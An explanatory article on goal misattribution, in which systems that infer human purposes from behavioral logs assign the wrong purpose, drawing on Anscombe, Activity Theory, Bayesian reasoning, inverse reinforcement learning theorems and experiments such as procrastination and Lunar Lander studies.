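# Misattributed purposes when systems infer human goals from behavioral logs

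## What it means for a system to get a purpose wrong

Many digital systems record what people do and use those records to infer what they want. Examples include fitness trackers, video feeds, online shops, advertising networks and AI assistants with access to a user's email. Goal misattribution occurs when such a system records behavior correctly but assigns it a purpose the person did not have. A purpose, or goal, is what someone was trying to bring about by an action.

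A woman walks her dog round the block. The tracker on her wrist correctly detects twenty minutes of walking and records them as exercise. But she went out because the dog needed to, and she would have stayed in if it could have let itself into a garden.

### Three different errors

Getting a purpose wrong is easy to confuse with two more familiar errors. A tracker gets the activity wrong when it logs a bus ride as cycling, and it gets a prediction wrong when it forecasts a walk for tomorrow that doesn't happen. Anyone who was on the bus can catch the first error, and anyone who waits until tomorrow can catch the second.

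A tracker can detect and forecast an activity correctly and still have the wrong purpose. Suppose a woman walks her dog every morning for a month, and the tracker labels the purpose "exercise". It detects all thirty walks and, after the first week, forecasts each one to within a few minutes. This accuracy doesn't show that the label is right, because a dog's needs can be as regular as a fitness plan, and both explanations lead to the same forecast. One can still estimate the odds of each purpose, starting from how common it is among people out walking at that hour. But the forecasts differ only when something happens that matters to one purpose and not to the other, such as the dog staying with the woman's sister for a week.

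A system can also be right about a person's purpose but wrong about their behavior. A tracker that correctly attributes its owner's morning walks to having a dog would still predict a walk on a morning when a neighbor took the dog out. A phone that mistakes a slow bicycle ride for a bus ride may still correctly infer that its owner was commuting.

### From signal to action

Five stages lie between the sensor on the woman's wrist and anything she notices the tracker doing.

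| Stage | In the dog walk | What would make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Twenty minutes of motion readings and positions | A faulty sensor |
| Activity label | "Walking, 7:10 to 7:30" | She was riding a bicycle slowly |
| Inferred purpose | "Exercise" | She went out for the dog |
| Stored claim | "Is trying to get fit" | She has no such aim, or gave it up last year |
| Later action | A prompt to walk faster tomorrow | The prompt serves an aim she does not have |

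The first two stages fill a behavioral log, a stored record of what a person did. *Understanding User Behavior Through Log Data and Analysis* (Dumais, Jeffries and colleagues, 2013) defines such logs broadly enough to include keystrokes, search queries, purchases and eye movements. Activity recognition is the step from signal to label, in which software works out from sensor data whether someone is walking, cooking or driving.

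Online services often don't need to work out what action a person took, because a click is already recorded as a click. Engineers call clicks, viewing time and similar behavior implicit feedback when a service treats them as signs of preference without asking the user. Implicit feedback can be hard to interpret even in simple cases. Dumais and colleagues point out that someone who leaves a page of search results without clicking may have found nothing useful, or may have read the answer on the results page itself. Even with some of the largest logs in existence, at Microsoft and Google, they listed the lack of information about people's motives as a drawback of log data.

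The system infers a purpose at the third stage. Google's *Building Personal Intelligence*, a paper on the personalized version of its Gemini assistant, describes a search through past restaurant reservations "to understand what you love". A reservation shows that somebody booked a table. Concluding that they love the restaurant is an inference, and a bad one if they book restaurants mainly to please clients. Once the system stores this inference, it becomes part of the user model, the set of claims about a person that the system uses in later decisions.

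To measure how often a system infers purposes correctly, researchers need ground truth, the correct answers against which they score its inferences. A video is enough to check an activity label such as "walking", but it doesn't directly show the person's purpose, so researchers either script the goal in advance or ask the person afterwards.

### One action, many descriptions

Better sensors would not remove the difficulty. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man working the handle of a pump that supplies a house with drinking water. Someone has poisoned the source, and the people in the house lead a murderous regime. The man knows all of this. He is moving his arm up and down, pumping water, replenishing the supply and poisoning the household. He is also casting an odd shadow on some rocks and making the pump click in a rhythm. All of these descriptions are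 true of the same action.

Only some of these descriptions relate to the man's purpose. Anscombe identified those by asking "Why?" in the sense that calls for a reason. *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching essay from God and the Good Life, applies this test to the pump example. If asked why he is poisoning the household, the man can answer that he wants good men to take power, but if asked why he is tapping out a rhythm, he can only answer that he didn't realize he was. Asking "Why?" repeatedly also puts the descriptions in order. In an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the man moves his arm because he is pumping, and he pumps because he is replenishing the water supply.

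Anscombe then changed one detail. A man at the same pump knows about the poison but says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. A camera pointed at the pump would record the same strokes of the handle for both men, and the deaths are the same, but poisoning the household is not one of the second man's purposes.

The woman is walking round the block to give the dog its outing. The walk also raises her heart rate and adds two thousand steps to her daily total. It is "exercise" in the sense of bodily exertion, which is a side effect of the walk, but not in the sense of something she does to get fit. A tracker can therefore label the walk "exercise" correctly if it uses the word only for exertion. The system makes a mistake when it stores the claim that she is trying to get fit.

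Behavior can still be evidence of intention. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks, 2004) highlights Anscombe's observation that we can usually see what people are doing intentionally. If someone is reading, for example, he normally intends to read. The tracker can just as safely infer that the woman meant to walk. It risks being wrong when it infers why she walked, and again with each further reason it infers behind that one.

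### Levels of purpose

Activity Theory, a school of psychology that began in the Soviet Union, sorts behavior into three levels, which software designers have since adopted. The psychologist Aleksei Leontiev set them out in *The Problem of Activity and Psychology*. Operations are the lowest level. They are the methods a person uses to carry something out under given conditions, often without thinking. Actions come next, and each has a conscious goal. An activity is the larger undertaking that actions belong to, and a motive drives it. A behavior can move between levels. For example, shifting gear is an action for a learner driver, who gives it full attention, but it becomes an operation with practice.

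Leontiev illustrates the difference between goal and motive with a person whose goal is to reach "point N". People can go there from completely different motives, and the same motive can lead a person to many different places. On the dog walk, shortening the lead at the curb is an operation, taking the dog round the block is an action, and looking after the dog is the activity. "Purpose" covers both goals and motives, so a claim about someone's purpose is clear only if it specifies the level. The tracker could be right that the woman set out to go round the block but wrong about the activity the walk belonged to.

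*What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) builds these levels into Tempo, a Stanford research system that infers people's life goals from screenshots of their computers. Tempo adds a fourth level on top, "strivings", for long-term pursuits that outlast any one project. Its operations record only what happened on the screen, and intent first appears at the level of actions.

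The first author's own data contained a clear case of goal misattribution. Tempo grouped messages about ethics-board logistics and the coordination of a paper under the activity of managing community engagement in the lab, and placed that activity under a striving to build social capital and professional visibility. The messages and their content were real, but the author had been doing administrative work.

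### False, incomplete, or beyond the owner's power to say

*Intention* contains a test that helps decide when "exercise" is plainly false. Anscombe held that a person cannot do one thing in order to bring about another while accepting that the first will not bring about the second. Suppose a doctor convinces the woman that a slow walk with a dozen stops does nothing for her fitness. If she picks up the lead anyway, but hangs it up again when her husband says he took the dog out at six, fitness was probably never her purpose.

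In a different household, "exercise" would be merely incomplete. The woman might have bought the dog partly to get herself out of the house, and might take the longer way round when she has time. The tracker would then have recorded one of her purposes and missed another. The omission could still matter, because on a wet morning the tracker might suggest the treadmill, which would not get the dog walked.

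People cannot always say why they acted. Anscombe accepted "for no particular reason" and "I don't know why I did it" as possible answers to her question "Why?". Speaks objects to her account on the grounds that people can deceive themselves and hold false beliefs about why they act. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch et al., 2026) likewise describes many goals in office work as unexpressed, or unknown even to the person pursuing them, and concludes that inference alone cannot give a complete picture of what someone wants.

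While correcting the system, one participant in the Tempo study could tell that an inferred goal was wrong but added, "I don't really know what the goal is myself." A researcher can use this report to mark the inference as an error, but not to identify the correct goal.

### Five kinds of misattribution

The simplest kind of error is the *wrong person*, in which a system attributes one person's purpose to another. A boy watches dinosaur videos on his grandmother's tablet, and the video service records his interest in dinosaurs as hers. Dumais and colleagues note that log analysts rarely know whether events at different times or on different machines come from the same person.

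The error on the dog walk was a *side effect taken for an aim*. Another case would be a health app that congratulates a man on his weight-loss plan when he cycles to work during a train strike. Systems that measure bodies are especially prone to this error, because almost everything people do affects their heart rate or step count, whatever their purpose.

When a system takes a *means for an end*, the person did intend what the system inferred, but only for the sake of something else. A student borrows six books on tax law to pass one exam, and the library's app lists tax law among her interests. In Leontiev's example, a person makes fishing gear and gives it to others for a share of the catch. Making the gear is the goal of the action, and food is the motive. Google's announcement of its assistant includes another example, a parent who appears in hundreds of photos at a golf course but is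 there out of love for a son.

A *mistake or habit taken for a choice* is harder to spot, since the log may be perfectly accurate. A commuter sets off for the office on a Saturday out of habit, and his phone's calendar assistant books him a desk. Anscombe again supplies a good model for mistakes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* quotes at length. A man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list has butter on it and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and the detective's record is correct. A shop's purchase log is like the detective's record, and a system that infers a taste for margarine from it has mistaken a slip for a preference. The same can happen with search logs. A person can switch to image search by accident, as Dumais and colleagues mention,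 and keep typing queries in the belief that they cover the whole web.

The last kind is a *past purpose taken for a present one*. A couple marries in March and still sees advertisements for wedding venues in the autumn. In Google's announcement, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) warns that the assistant may struggle with timing, and gives divorces as an example. New behavior does not always expose the error, because a person can continue an activity after the original motive has gone. The woman with the tracker might keep walking the same loop after her dog dies, to see the neighbors she has got to know, and the log would look much the same, with fewer stops.

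## Why a record of behavior does not settle its purpose

After a month, the woman's tracker has thirty morning walks on file. Thirty walks look like better evidence of her purpose than one. Whether they are depends on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. For goals, it reads:

P(goal | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal), the prior, is the probability of a goal before the system looks at the log. P(behavior | goal), the likelihood, is how probable the logged behavior would be if the person had that goal. To get the probability of each goal given the behavior, the system multiplies the prior and likelihood for each goal, then rescales the products so they add up to 1.

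Suppose that 60% of the people out walking at ten past seven are there for exercise and 40% are there for a dog, and that both groups go out on 90% of mornings, each morning independently of the last. After one logged walk, multiplying the probability of the walk by each group's share gives 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for exercise and 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for the dog, which rescale to 0.6 and 0.4. After thirty walks, the products are 0.9³⁰ × 0.6 ≈ 0.025 and 0.9³⁰ × 0.4 ≈ 0.017, which still rescale to 0.6 and 0.4, as would the products after three hundred walks.

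After a month, the tracker therefore has no more evidence of her purpose than it had on the first morning. Its 60% estimate still describes walkers in general. The estimate would change only if the log showed her doing something more likely under one purpose than the other, such as walking or staying home while the dog was away for a week.

The calculation also relies on the two 90% figures, which are not in the log. Suppose the tracker's designers wrongly guess that dog owners go out on only 80% of mornings. Each logged walk then multiplies the odds of exercise by 0.9/0.8. After thirty walks, a weak guess that she walks for exercise has risen to a probability of 98%, even though she has done nothing differently.

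### Many rewards fit the same behavior

Computer scientists study a general version of this problem, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each outcome or action, and software learns to collect as much reward as it can. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes IRL as the reverse, an attempt to extract the reward function from observed behavior.

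The formal setting has a set of states S, a set of actions A and a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy π is a rule for what to do in each state. Given these, the task is to find a reward function R for which π is optimal, meaning no other policy has a higher expected total discounted reward.

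A real system sees a finite list of states and actions, not a whole policy. Steinhardt and Evans, two machine-learning researchers writing on the AI Alignment Forum, give the version of Bayes' rule for this case:

P(R | log) ∝ P(R) × P(a₀ | s₀, R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, R)

The dog-walk calculation was a small example, with two candidate rewards and thirty actions.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, goes through the derivation. Number the actions so that the observed one is always action 1, and let the reward depend only on the state. P₁ is the table of transition probabilities for the observed action and Pₐ is the table for some other action a. The observed policy is optimal exactly when, for every other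 action:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the total discounted reward the person can expect from each state if she follows her policy. The inequality therefore requires that switching to another action never leads her, on average, to a better state.

If R is zero everywhere, the left-hand side is zero and the inequality holds, whatever the person did. Every possible log is therefore consistent with a person who cares about nothing, and also with one who finds every state equally good.

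Nobody would accept those answers, but ruling them out still leaves more than one. The inequalities are linear, so if a reward for fitness and a reward for the dog's comfort both satisfy them, every blend of the two does as well. The log of the dog walk fits a woman who cares almost entirely about the dog, one who cares almost entirely about fitness, and everyone in between. This problem, in which several purposes fit the same record equally well, is called underdetermination.

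Many reward functions can make the same observed policy optimal, a problem Ng and Russell called "degeneracy". They proposed choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the all-zero reward, under which every policy does equally well, and a computer can find the answer efficiently. But the rule only breaks ties, and there is no particular reason why a person's real purpose should be the one that makes her other options look worst.

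Better data can remove some of the ambiguity. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that if a person's choices contain a certain kind of randomness, one can recover that person's reward, up to a constant, from behavior under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. A tracker is unlikely to get either kind of data, because it records one woman on one street and cannot change how heavily she discounts future rewards.

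### Wanting something and being good at getting it

People often don't act optimally, although Ng and Russell assumed that the observed person does. Suppose a man pays for a gym membership all year and never goes. He may want to get fit and be bad at following through, or he may have stopped caring in January and forgotten to cancel. To choose between these explanations, a system has to infer both what he wants and how well he pursues it.

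Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone cannot separate a person's goals from how they pursue them. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is a "planner" that turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that makes the pair compatible with that policy.

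Let p be the planner that outputs the policy π no matter what reward function R it is given. Then p(R) = π for every R, so the behavior does not rule out any reward function.

This is worse than the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found, because watching the person in more environments may not help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the theorem holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every state. They also conclude from earlier work on corrupted rewards that, whatever an assistant does for the person, its regret (the shortfall from the best it could have done) is at least half the worst possible under some compatible reward.

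An obvious reply is that a planner that ignores its reward is a silly explanation, and that a sensible system would prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea using Kolmogorov complexity, which measures the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They found three absurd explanations that do very well on this measure. In terms of the dog walk, they are:

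- The woman wants nothing, and she simply does what she does.
- She wants, at each moment, to do exactly what she is doing, and she always picks what she wants most at that moment.
- She hates, at each moment, exactly what she is doing, and she always picks what she hates most.

These absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation of her behavior can be. Every explanation includes a planner and a reward that together produce her policy, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the policy itself. Each absurd explanation consists of that description plus a line or two of code.

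A sensible explanation probably has to be longer, because it must specify a person's biases and how strong each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of a person would have to include such details. They call this part of their argument mostly qualitative and state its conclusion as a conjecture.

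The result about opposites is firmer. If we take the correct explanation of a person, flip the sign of everything she wants, and make the planner pursue the reverse of whatever reward it receives, the two changes cancel and the behavior stays the same. Flipping two signs adds very little to the program in any reasonable programming language, so we cannot use simplicity to tell what a person wants from its opposite.

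People nevertheless routinely judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", not learned from observation, about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They argue that any system that infers human preferences needs some of these assumptions too.

A fitness app's log is consistent with the theory that its user hates everything she does. Any engineer would exclude that theory, but only by assumption. Less absurd cases need an assumption too. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available. He may value smoking, or he may be addicted and in denial about his health. Both theories can predict that he will smoke in a wide range of circumstances, so even a very rich log might not be enough to determine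 whether an assistant should offer him a cigarette.

### False assumptions about the person

A system has to assume something about how people choose, and it can infer the wrong goal if that assumption is false. Such a false assumption is called misspecification. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. If a system assumes that he knew it was closed, it will infer that he wanted something else, such as a walk.

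The inference depends heavily on whether the man knew the café was closed, as some made-up numbers show. Before seeing the log, the system assigns a 90% probability to his wanting a coffee and 10% to his wanting a stroll. A man out for a stroll would come this way one time in ten. A man who wanted coffee but knew the café was closed would go there perhaps 1% of the time. Multiplying each initial probability by the matching chance gives 0.009 for coffee and 0.01 for the stroll, so the stroll is slightly more likely. If he didn't know the café was closed, the 1% rises to about 60%, and the probability that he wanted coffee is 98%.

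Another of their examples is a system that infers a woman's goals from the keys she presses on her laptop. She keeps forgetting her passwords and resetting them, so the system might conclude that resetting passwords is her goal. Modeling her as having limited knowledge would not easily fix this, because people forget some strings of characters and remember others. A system may also wrongly assume that someone could have taken an action, and infer from his not taking it that he strongly wanted to avoid it.

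In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2023) considered a system that assumes one rule for how people turn rewards into behavior, while the person follows another. The system finds a reward that would produce the observed behavior under its own rule. They asked when this reward is certain to agree with the true one despite the false assumption.

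They used two standards of agreement. The stricter requires both rewards to rank all possible policies in the same order, and the looser requires only that both have the same optimal policies. The table gives their results for the three rules that IRL researchers use most.

| Assumed rule | How the person supposedly chooses | False assumptions that leave the full ranking correct | False assumptions that leave the optimal policies correct |
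|---|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Always takes a best action | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Takes action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(a)), where Q(a) is the total reward to expect after a | A wrong β, the number for how reliably the person picks better actions | Any rule under which the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often |
| Maximal causal entropy | Balances reward against keeping her actions random, with weight α | A wrong α | Some, but with no simple description |

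Boltzmann rationality is the most robust of the three. A system that uses it can badly misjudge how error-prone someone is and still recover what she wants, as long as her errors are occasional slips. But if the man at the café goes every Monday, not knowing that it closes on Mondays, his most frequent action is not the best one for getting coffee, so the guarantee does not apply.

None of the three rules can cope with a wrong discount factor or transition function. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 the rewards rank all policies in the same order, at 1 they rank them in opposite orders, and at 0.5 they are almost unrelated. Skalse and Abate proved that if the assumed discount factor or transition function is wrong by any amount, no system using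 these rules can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one. In their 2023 paper, they had presumed that values close to the true ones would still give a reward close to the true one.

They explain the result for discounting with a choice between a direct route and a detour. Suppose a person counts a reward that comes one step later at 95% of its value. If we take any reward function, add 950 points to the first leg of the detour and subtract 1,000 from the second, the changes cancel for this person, since 950 − 0.95 × 1,000 = 0. She behaves the same way under the original and changed reward functions, so a system watching her will infer the same thing in either case.

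Now suppose the system uses a discount factor of 0.90. In its calculation the changes don't cancel, because 950 − 0.90 × 1,000 leaves 50 points in favor of the detour. With changes a thousand times larger, the difference is 50,000 points, enough to outweigh everything else in the reward function. The two reward functions are now far apart, and the system's single answer can't be close to both. A discount factor of 0.949 would cause the same problem if the changes were larger still.

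A wrong transition function causes problems in a similar way. Their example is a grid with a slippery floor, where someone who tries to step right is equally likely to go straight right, up and right, or down and right. One reward function might give 1 point for each of these moves, while another subtracts 1 point for the straight move and gives 2 for each diagonal one. Both average 1 point per attempt, so they lead to the same behavior on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the first rewards stepping right and the second penalizes it.

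Small errors in recording the behavior itself can also reverse the preference that a system infers. This is possible when someone barely cares which of two things happens and so acts almost at random. Skalse and Abate prove that ignoring such faint preferences does not restore the guarantee.

These are worst-case results. One troublesome pair of rewards is enough to break a guarantee, even if a system would do well on nearly all the others. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and point out that prior knowledge about what people want could exclude the troublesome pairs. If a person cares about only one event, for example, a wrong discount factor does no harm. Their theorems therefore don't show how often real systems get purposes wrong, but they do undermine the idea that a roughly accurate model of a person will give a roughly accurate account of what she wants. Published estimates of how steeply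 people discount the future vary a good deal, so designers can't expect to get the discount factor exactly right.

### Ninety-nine days out of a hundred

Steinhardt and Evans argue that a system with a false model of a person will often still predict that person's behavior well. Suppose a student spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system that thinks she enjoys boring tasks will predict her behavior correctly on 99 days out of 100. A system that understands her goal but has a few details of her plan wrong might miss two days, in which case it scores 98% and looks like the worse model.

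One objection is that, in real life, an observer could look at how the student does her boring task. Someone preparing for an exam reads different pages, in a different order, from someone reading for pleasure. A system that understood her goal could predict these details, and would do better on a finer measure than the percentage of days predicted correctly. One such measure is the log-score, which adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to what actually happened.

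Steinhardt and Evans call this objection reasonable and answer it with an example from linguistics. Models that treat a sentence as a string of words had better log-scores for predicting text than models built on trees. Researchers had expected the opposite, because linguistic theory holds that sentences have a tree structure. The trees helped mainly in rare sentences with long or nested dependencies, which had little effect on the total score. Steinhardt and Evans think a person's plans could be similar, with the correct goal improving predictions only on a few unusual days.

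This argument from analogy shows only that a wrong model can score higher than the right one. How often that would happen with human goals depends on how detailed the log is and how good the competing models are. Still, it is easy to construct an example on the finer measure. Suppose a system has wrongly inferred that the student likes boring tasks. It assigns 99% probability to what she does on each of the first 99 days and 1% to what she does on day 100, for a log-score of about −5.6. A system that has inferred the right goal and assigns 94% to what she does on each of the hundred days scores about −6.2, which is worse.

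Many logs leave out the events that would reveal a person's purpose. Steinhardt and Evans observe that online services would probably record a student reading course notes and Wikipedia on most days, but are less likely to record her taking the final exam or getting an internship because of her grade. A system could then infer the wrong purpose and still fit every day in the log.

### The inversion problem

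*The Inversion Problem*, by Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), makes a related argument from psychology. In an inversion problem, a designer wants to know a mental state, such as a preference, but the data contain only behavior. Kleinberg and colleagues contrast this with a pure prediction problem, in which only the behavior matters, and argue that engineers regularly mistake inversion problems for prediction problems.

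Their main example is an imaginary smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks the kitchen. It always keeps milk in stock, and it finds new foods that the owner turns out to like. But the owner can't resist Doritos, and has always limited how many he eats by buying only a few small bags. The pantry records that every bag gets eaten and orders larger ones, and then more of them. The owner ends up eating far more Doritos than he wants to, and isn't sure he would pay to keep the pantry.

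The pantry predicts very well what its owner will eat, but it was supposed to learn what he prefers. Another year of data would improve its predictions without helping it identify why he wanted the small bags.

Kleinberg and colleagues compare behavioral data to sonar. A submarine commander who wants to know what is nearby has only the times that sound waves take to return. To convert those times into distances, the commander needs a physical theory of how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water. Inferring mental states from behavior likewise requires a theory of how mental states produce behavior. Nobody thinks they can read raw sonar data without a theory, but the meaning of a click or an empty bag seems obvious.

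Psychology can supply part of the theory, since psychologists have studied self-control, habit and fatigue for decades. But most of their findings show the direction of an effect and not its size. Kleinberg and colleagues say that inversion would need mathematical models of these effects, most of which did not exist when they wrote. They also knew of no formal technique for combining such models with machine learning.

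Even with a complete theory of self-control, someone would still have to decide which of the owner's two wishes a pantry ought to serve, because an eating log does not show this. Kleinberg and colleagues define "preferences" as what people would choose if they chose deliberately and consciously, and they accept that nobody can measure true preferences. Their definition is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann described, though it is a sensible one, and most people with a weakness for Doritos would probably agree with it.

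### When the purpose does not matter

Many systems can work without knowing anyone's purpose. A hallway light that comes on at 7:05 is just as useful whether the resident is going out to jog or to walk a dog. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that if a social network's only goal is to maximize engagement, predicting engagement is enough. Skalse and Abate similarly say that in imitation learning, where software copies an expert's behavior, the inferred reward need not match the expert's intentions as long as it helps with the copying.

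Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a mathematical guarantee. Their algorithm performs almost as well as an expert, judged by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never find out what that reward is. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the software can measure. For a driver, these might be speed, distance from other cars and time spent in each lane. The software looks for a policy whose expected feature totals, μ, are close to the expert's, μ_E. If w is the expert's list of weights, the difference in performance is:

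|w·μ − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ − μ_E‖

If the weights w have size at most 1, software whose feature totals are within 0.01 of the expert's will also perform within 0.01 of the expert. This holds for any such weights, so the software can match the expert this closely without determining whether the expert keeps to the slow lane for safety or to save fuel.

This guarantee addresses the worries about underdetermination, but it covers only the features that the engineers chose to measure, in the environment where the expert was driving. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often prefer to learn a reward because they want software to do more than copy people, for example by outperforming them or working in new environments.

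The purpose matters again when the environment changes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a reward learned in one environment can rank policies in reverse order in another. This can happen even if the two environments differ only slightly, and even if the system's model of how the person chooses is correct. Steinhardt and Evans make the same point about forecasts. If a shortcut to the student's goal appears, a system that has inferred that she enjoys boring tasks will predict that she will keep doing them.

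If the woman with the tracker moved to a house with a garden, she would only need to open the back door instead of going out for a walk. A tracker that had classified her as a fitness walker would still predict a walk at ten past seven.

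## Experiments in which the true goal is known

The theorems about inferred rewards mostly describe the worst case. To find out what usually happens, researchers need to know the true goal, and they know it most exactly when they supply it themselves. They either write a program that pursues a known goal in a humanlike way or give a person a goal and record what she does.

### A procrastinator who cares

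Steinhardt and Evans tested IRL on a hypothetical person, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Each day she either waits, which loses her no points, or works, which loses her 1 point and later earns her R points, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. After the ninth day she can no longer earn R. The system is given the 1-point penalty for working and has to infer R, which represents how much she cares about finishing. Alice waits for eight days and does the work on the ninth.

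A perfectly rational person wouldn't do that. If R is comfortably above 1, the paper is worth the tedium, and the penalty makes the first day the best day to write it. If R is below 1, the paper is never worth writing. So if Alice were rational and waited on day one, we could infer that she didn't care much about her paper.

The system assumed Alice was Boltzmann-rational, which allowed for her sometimes picking the worse action, and it estimated how error-prone she was along with R. One idle day could be a mistake, but six in a row were hard to explain that way, so by the sixth day the system assigned a very high probability to R being below 1.

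After Alice wrote the paper, the estimate of R rose only to about where it had started. The system was no longer confident in its wrong answer, but it had no other answer to replace it. It now explained all nine days by treating Alice as highly erratic, and erratic actions are weak evidence of what a person wants.

Steinhardt and Evans also ran a second model, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give much less weight to outcomes that are not immediate. Suppose Alice counts tomorrow's tedium at half its size. Every morning, the tedium of working counts as 1 point if she works today and 0.5 if she works tomorrow, so she puts it off. On the ninth day she can't put it off any longer, and she works if she cares enough. The second model never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

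The second model had an advantage because Steinhardt and Evans included Alice's weakness among the possibilities it covered. A real person who puts off work might have a different weakness, or be waiting for a co-author. A single hypothetical example also can't show how common the error is. But the first model's assumption is a standard one in IRL and procrastination is common, so the example is more troubling than most of the worst cases in the theorems.

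### Habits, false beliefs and overlooked options

Ordinary habits can cause similar trouble. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, describe someone who leaves home for either a grocery store or the office. Two routes to the store take equally long, and he always takes the one that starts north, through a park. If he sets off east, anyone who knows this habit will guess that he is going to work. A system that assumes only that he takes efficient routes can't tell where he is going, because east is an efficient start for both destinations.

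In one experiment on a small simulated grid, each system was given the first 20% to 40% of a walker's route and had to infer the destination. The system that assumed the walker behaved optimally had F1 scores of about 0.3 to 0.5, roughly what guessing would achieve. (F1 combines false alarms and misses into one number, and 1 is perfect.) Systems that had learned from examples of the walker's own routes scored 1. The task was easy for them because, with this walker's habits, the first step reveals the destination. They also needed past routes labeled with their destinations. A phone can often get these labels because its log records where each trip ended. The end point is less helpful for a dog walk, which ends at the front door whatever its purpose.

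People also act on false beliefs, like the man who walked to the closed café. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) studies people who misunderstand how a device responds to its controls. Someone who thinks a joystick is less sensitive than it is will push it too far, and an observer who assumes this person understands the joystick may conclude that they meant to end up where they did.

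The system first observes a person doing several tasks whose goals it has been given, and infers what she must believe about the controls for her actions to make sense. It then takes those beliefs into account when it infers her goals on new tasks. The first step needs more than one task because anything she does on a single task could be explained by assuming she expects every button to take her straight to the target.

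In a simulated grid, a standard IRL system that assumed the simulated person's beliefs were correct failed to recover that person's rewards. The same system recovered them accurately once it used the learned beliefs. Another version, which tried to learn beliefs and rewards at the same time, beat random guessing but did much worse than the two-step method, as Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result would suggest.

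Reddy and his colleagues then had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed a lot, as though they underestimated gravity. Their play best fit a belief that the game ran more slowly than it did. The system then replaced each key press with an action that would have the effect the player seemed to expect. Players crashed less and landed more often, and their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

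This is good evidence that the help was useful, but weaker evidence that the system had inferred the players' beliefs correctly, because nobody could check those beliefs directly. The assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft may be easier to land. For an everyday tracker, the bigger obstacle is the first step, because it rarely has records of its owner acting for reasons that are already known.

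A system can also be wrong about which options a person had. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping is all he notices, though a cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the same shelf. A robot that thinks he compared the two will infer that he likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

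One experiment measured the damage done when a robot is wrong about which options a person had, using simulated grids containing lava and a goal worth 2 points. A simulated person chose the best path from her list of options. A robot that assumed a different list inferred her preferences from that choice and planned its own route. The robot's regret was the number of points it lost, scored by her true preferences, compared with a robot that knew her real options.

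The median regret was zero for every type of mistake tested, so the robot's false assumption often made no difference to the route. Under certain symmetry conditions, these mistakes provably cancel out on average. Average regret was much higher, at 2.06 points, when the best path was only on the robot's list and the robot had also missed some of the person's real options. It was 0.23 when the robot's list contained all the person's real options plus some imaginary ones.

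In the bad case, the robot could infer the opposite of what the person wants. Suppose she has only two paths, both long and both crossing lava, and she takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list of her options omits the other path and wrongly includes several shorter ones with less lava. Her path is the longest on that list and has the most lava, so the robot concludes that she prefers long paths through lava.

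Freedman and her co-authors suggest that designers should err on the side of assuming too many options. That would help in the lava case, but the robot in the peanut case had already assumed too many. The average of 2.06 comes from only 24 runs, and a single run that lost 24.7 points accounts for about half of it. The researchers also drew the option lists at random, so the results don't show how often real people's options would lead to such a large loss.

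### From a slightly wrong model to a wrong reward

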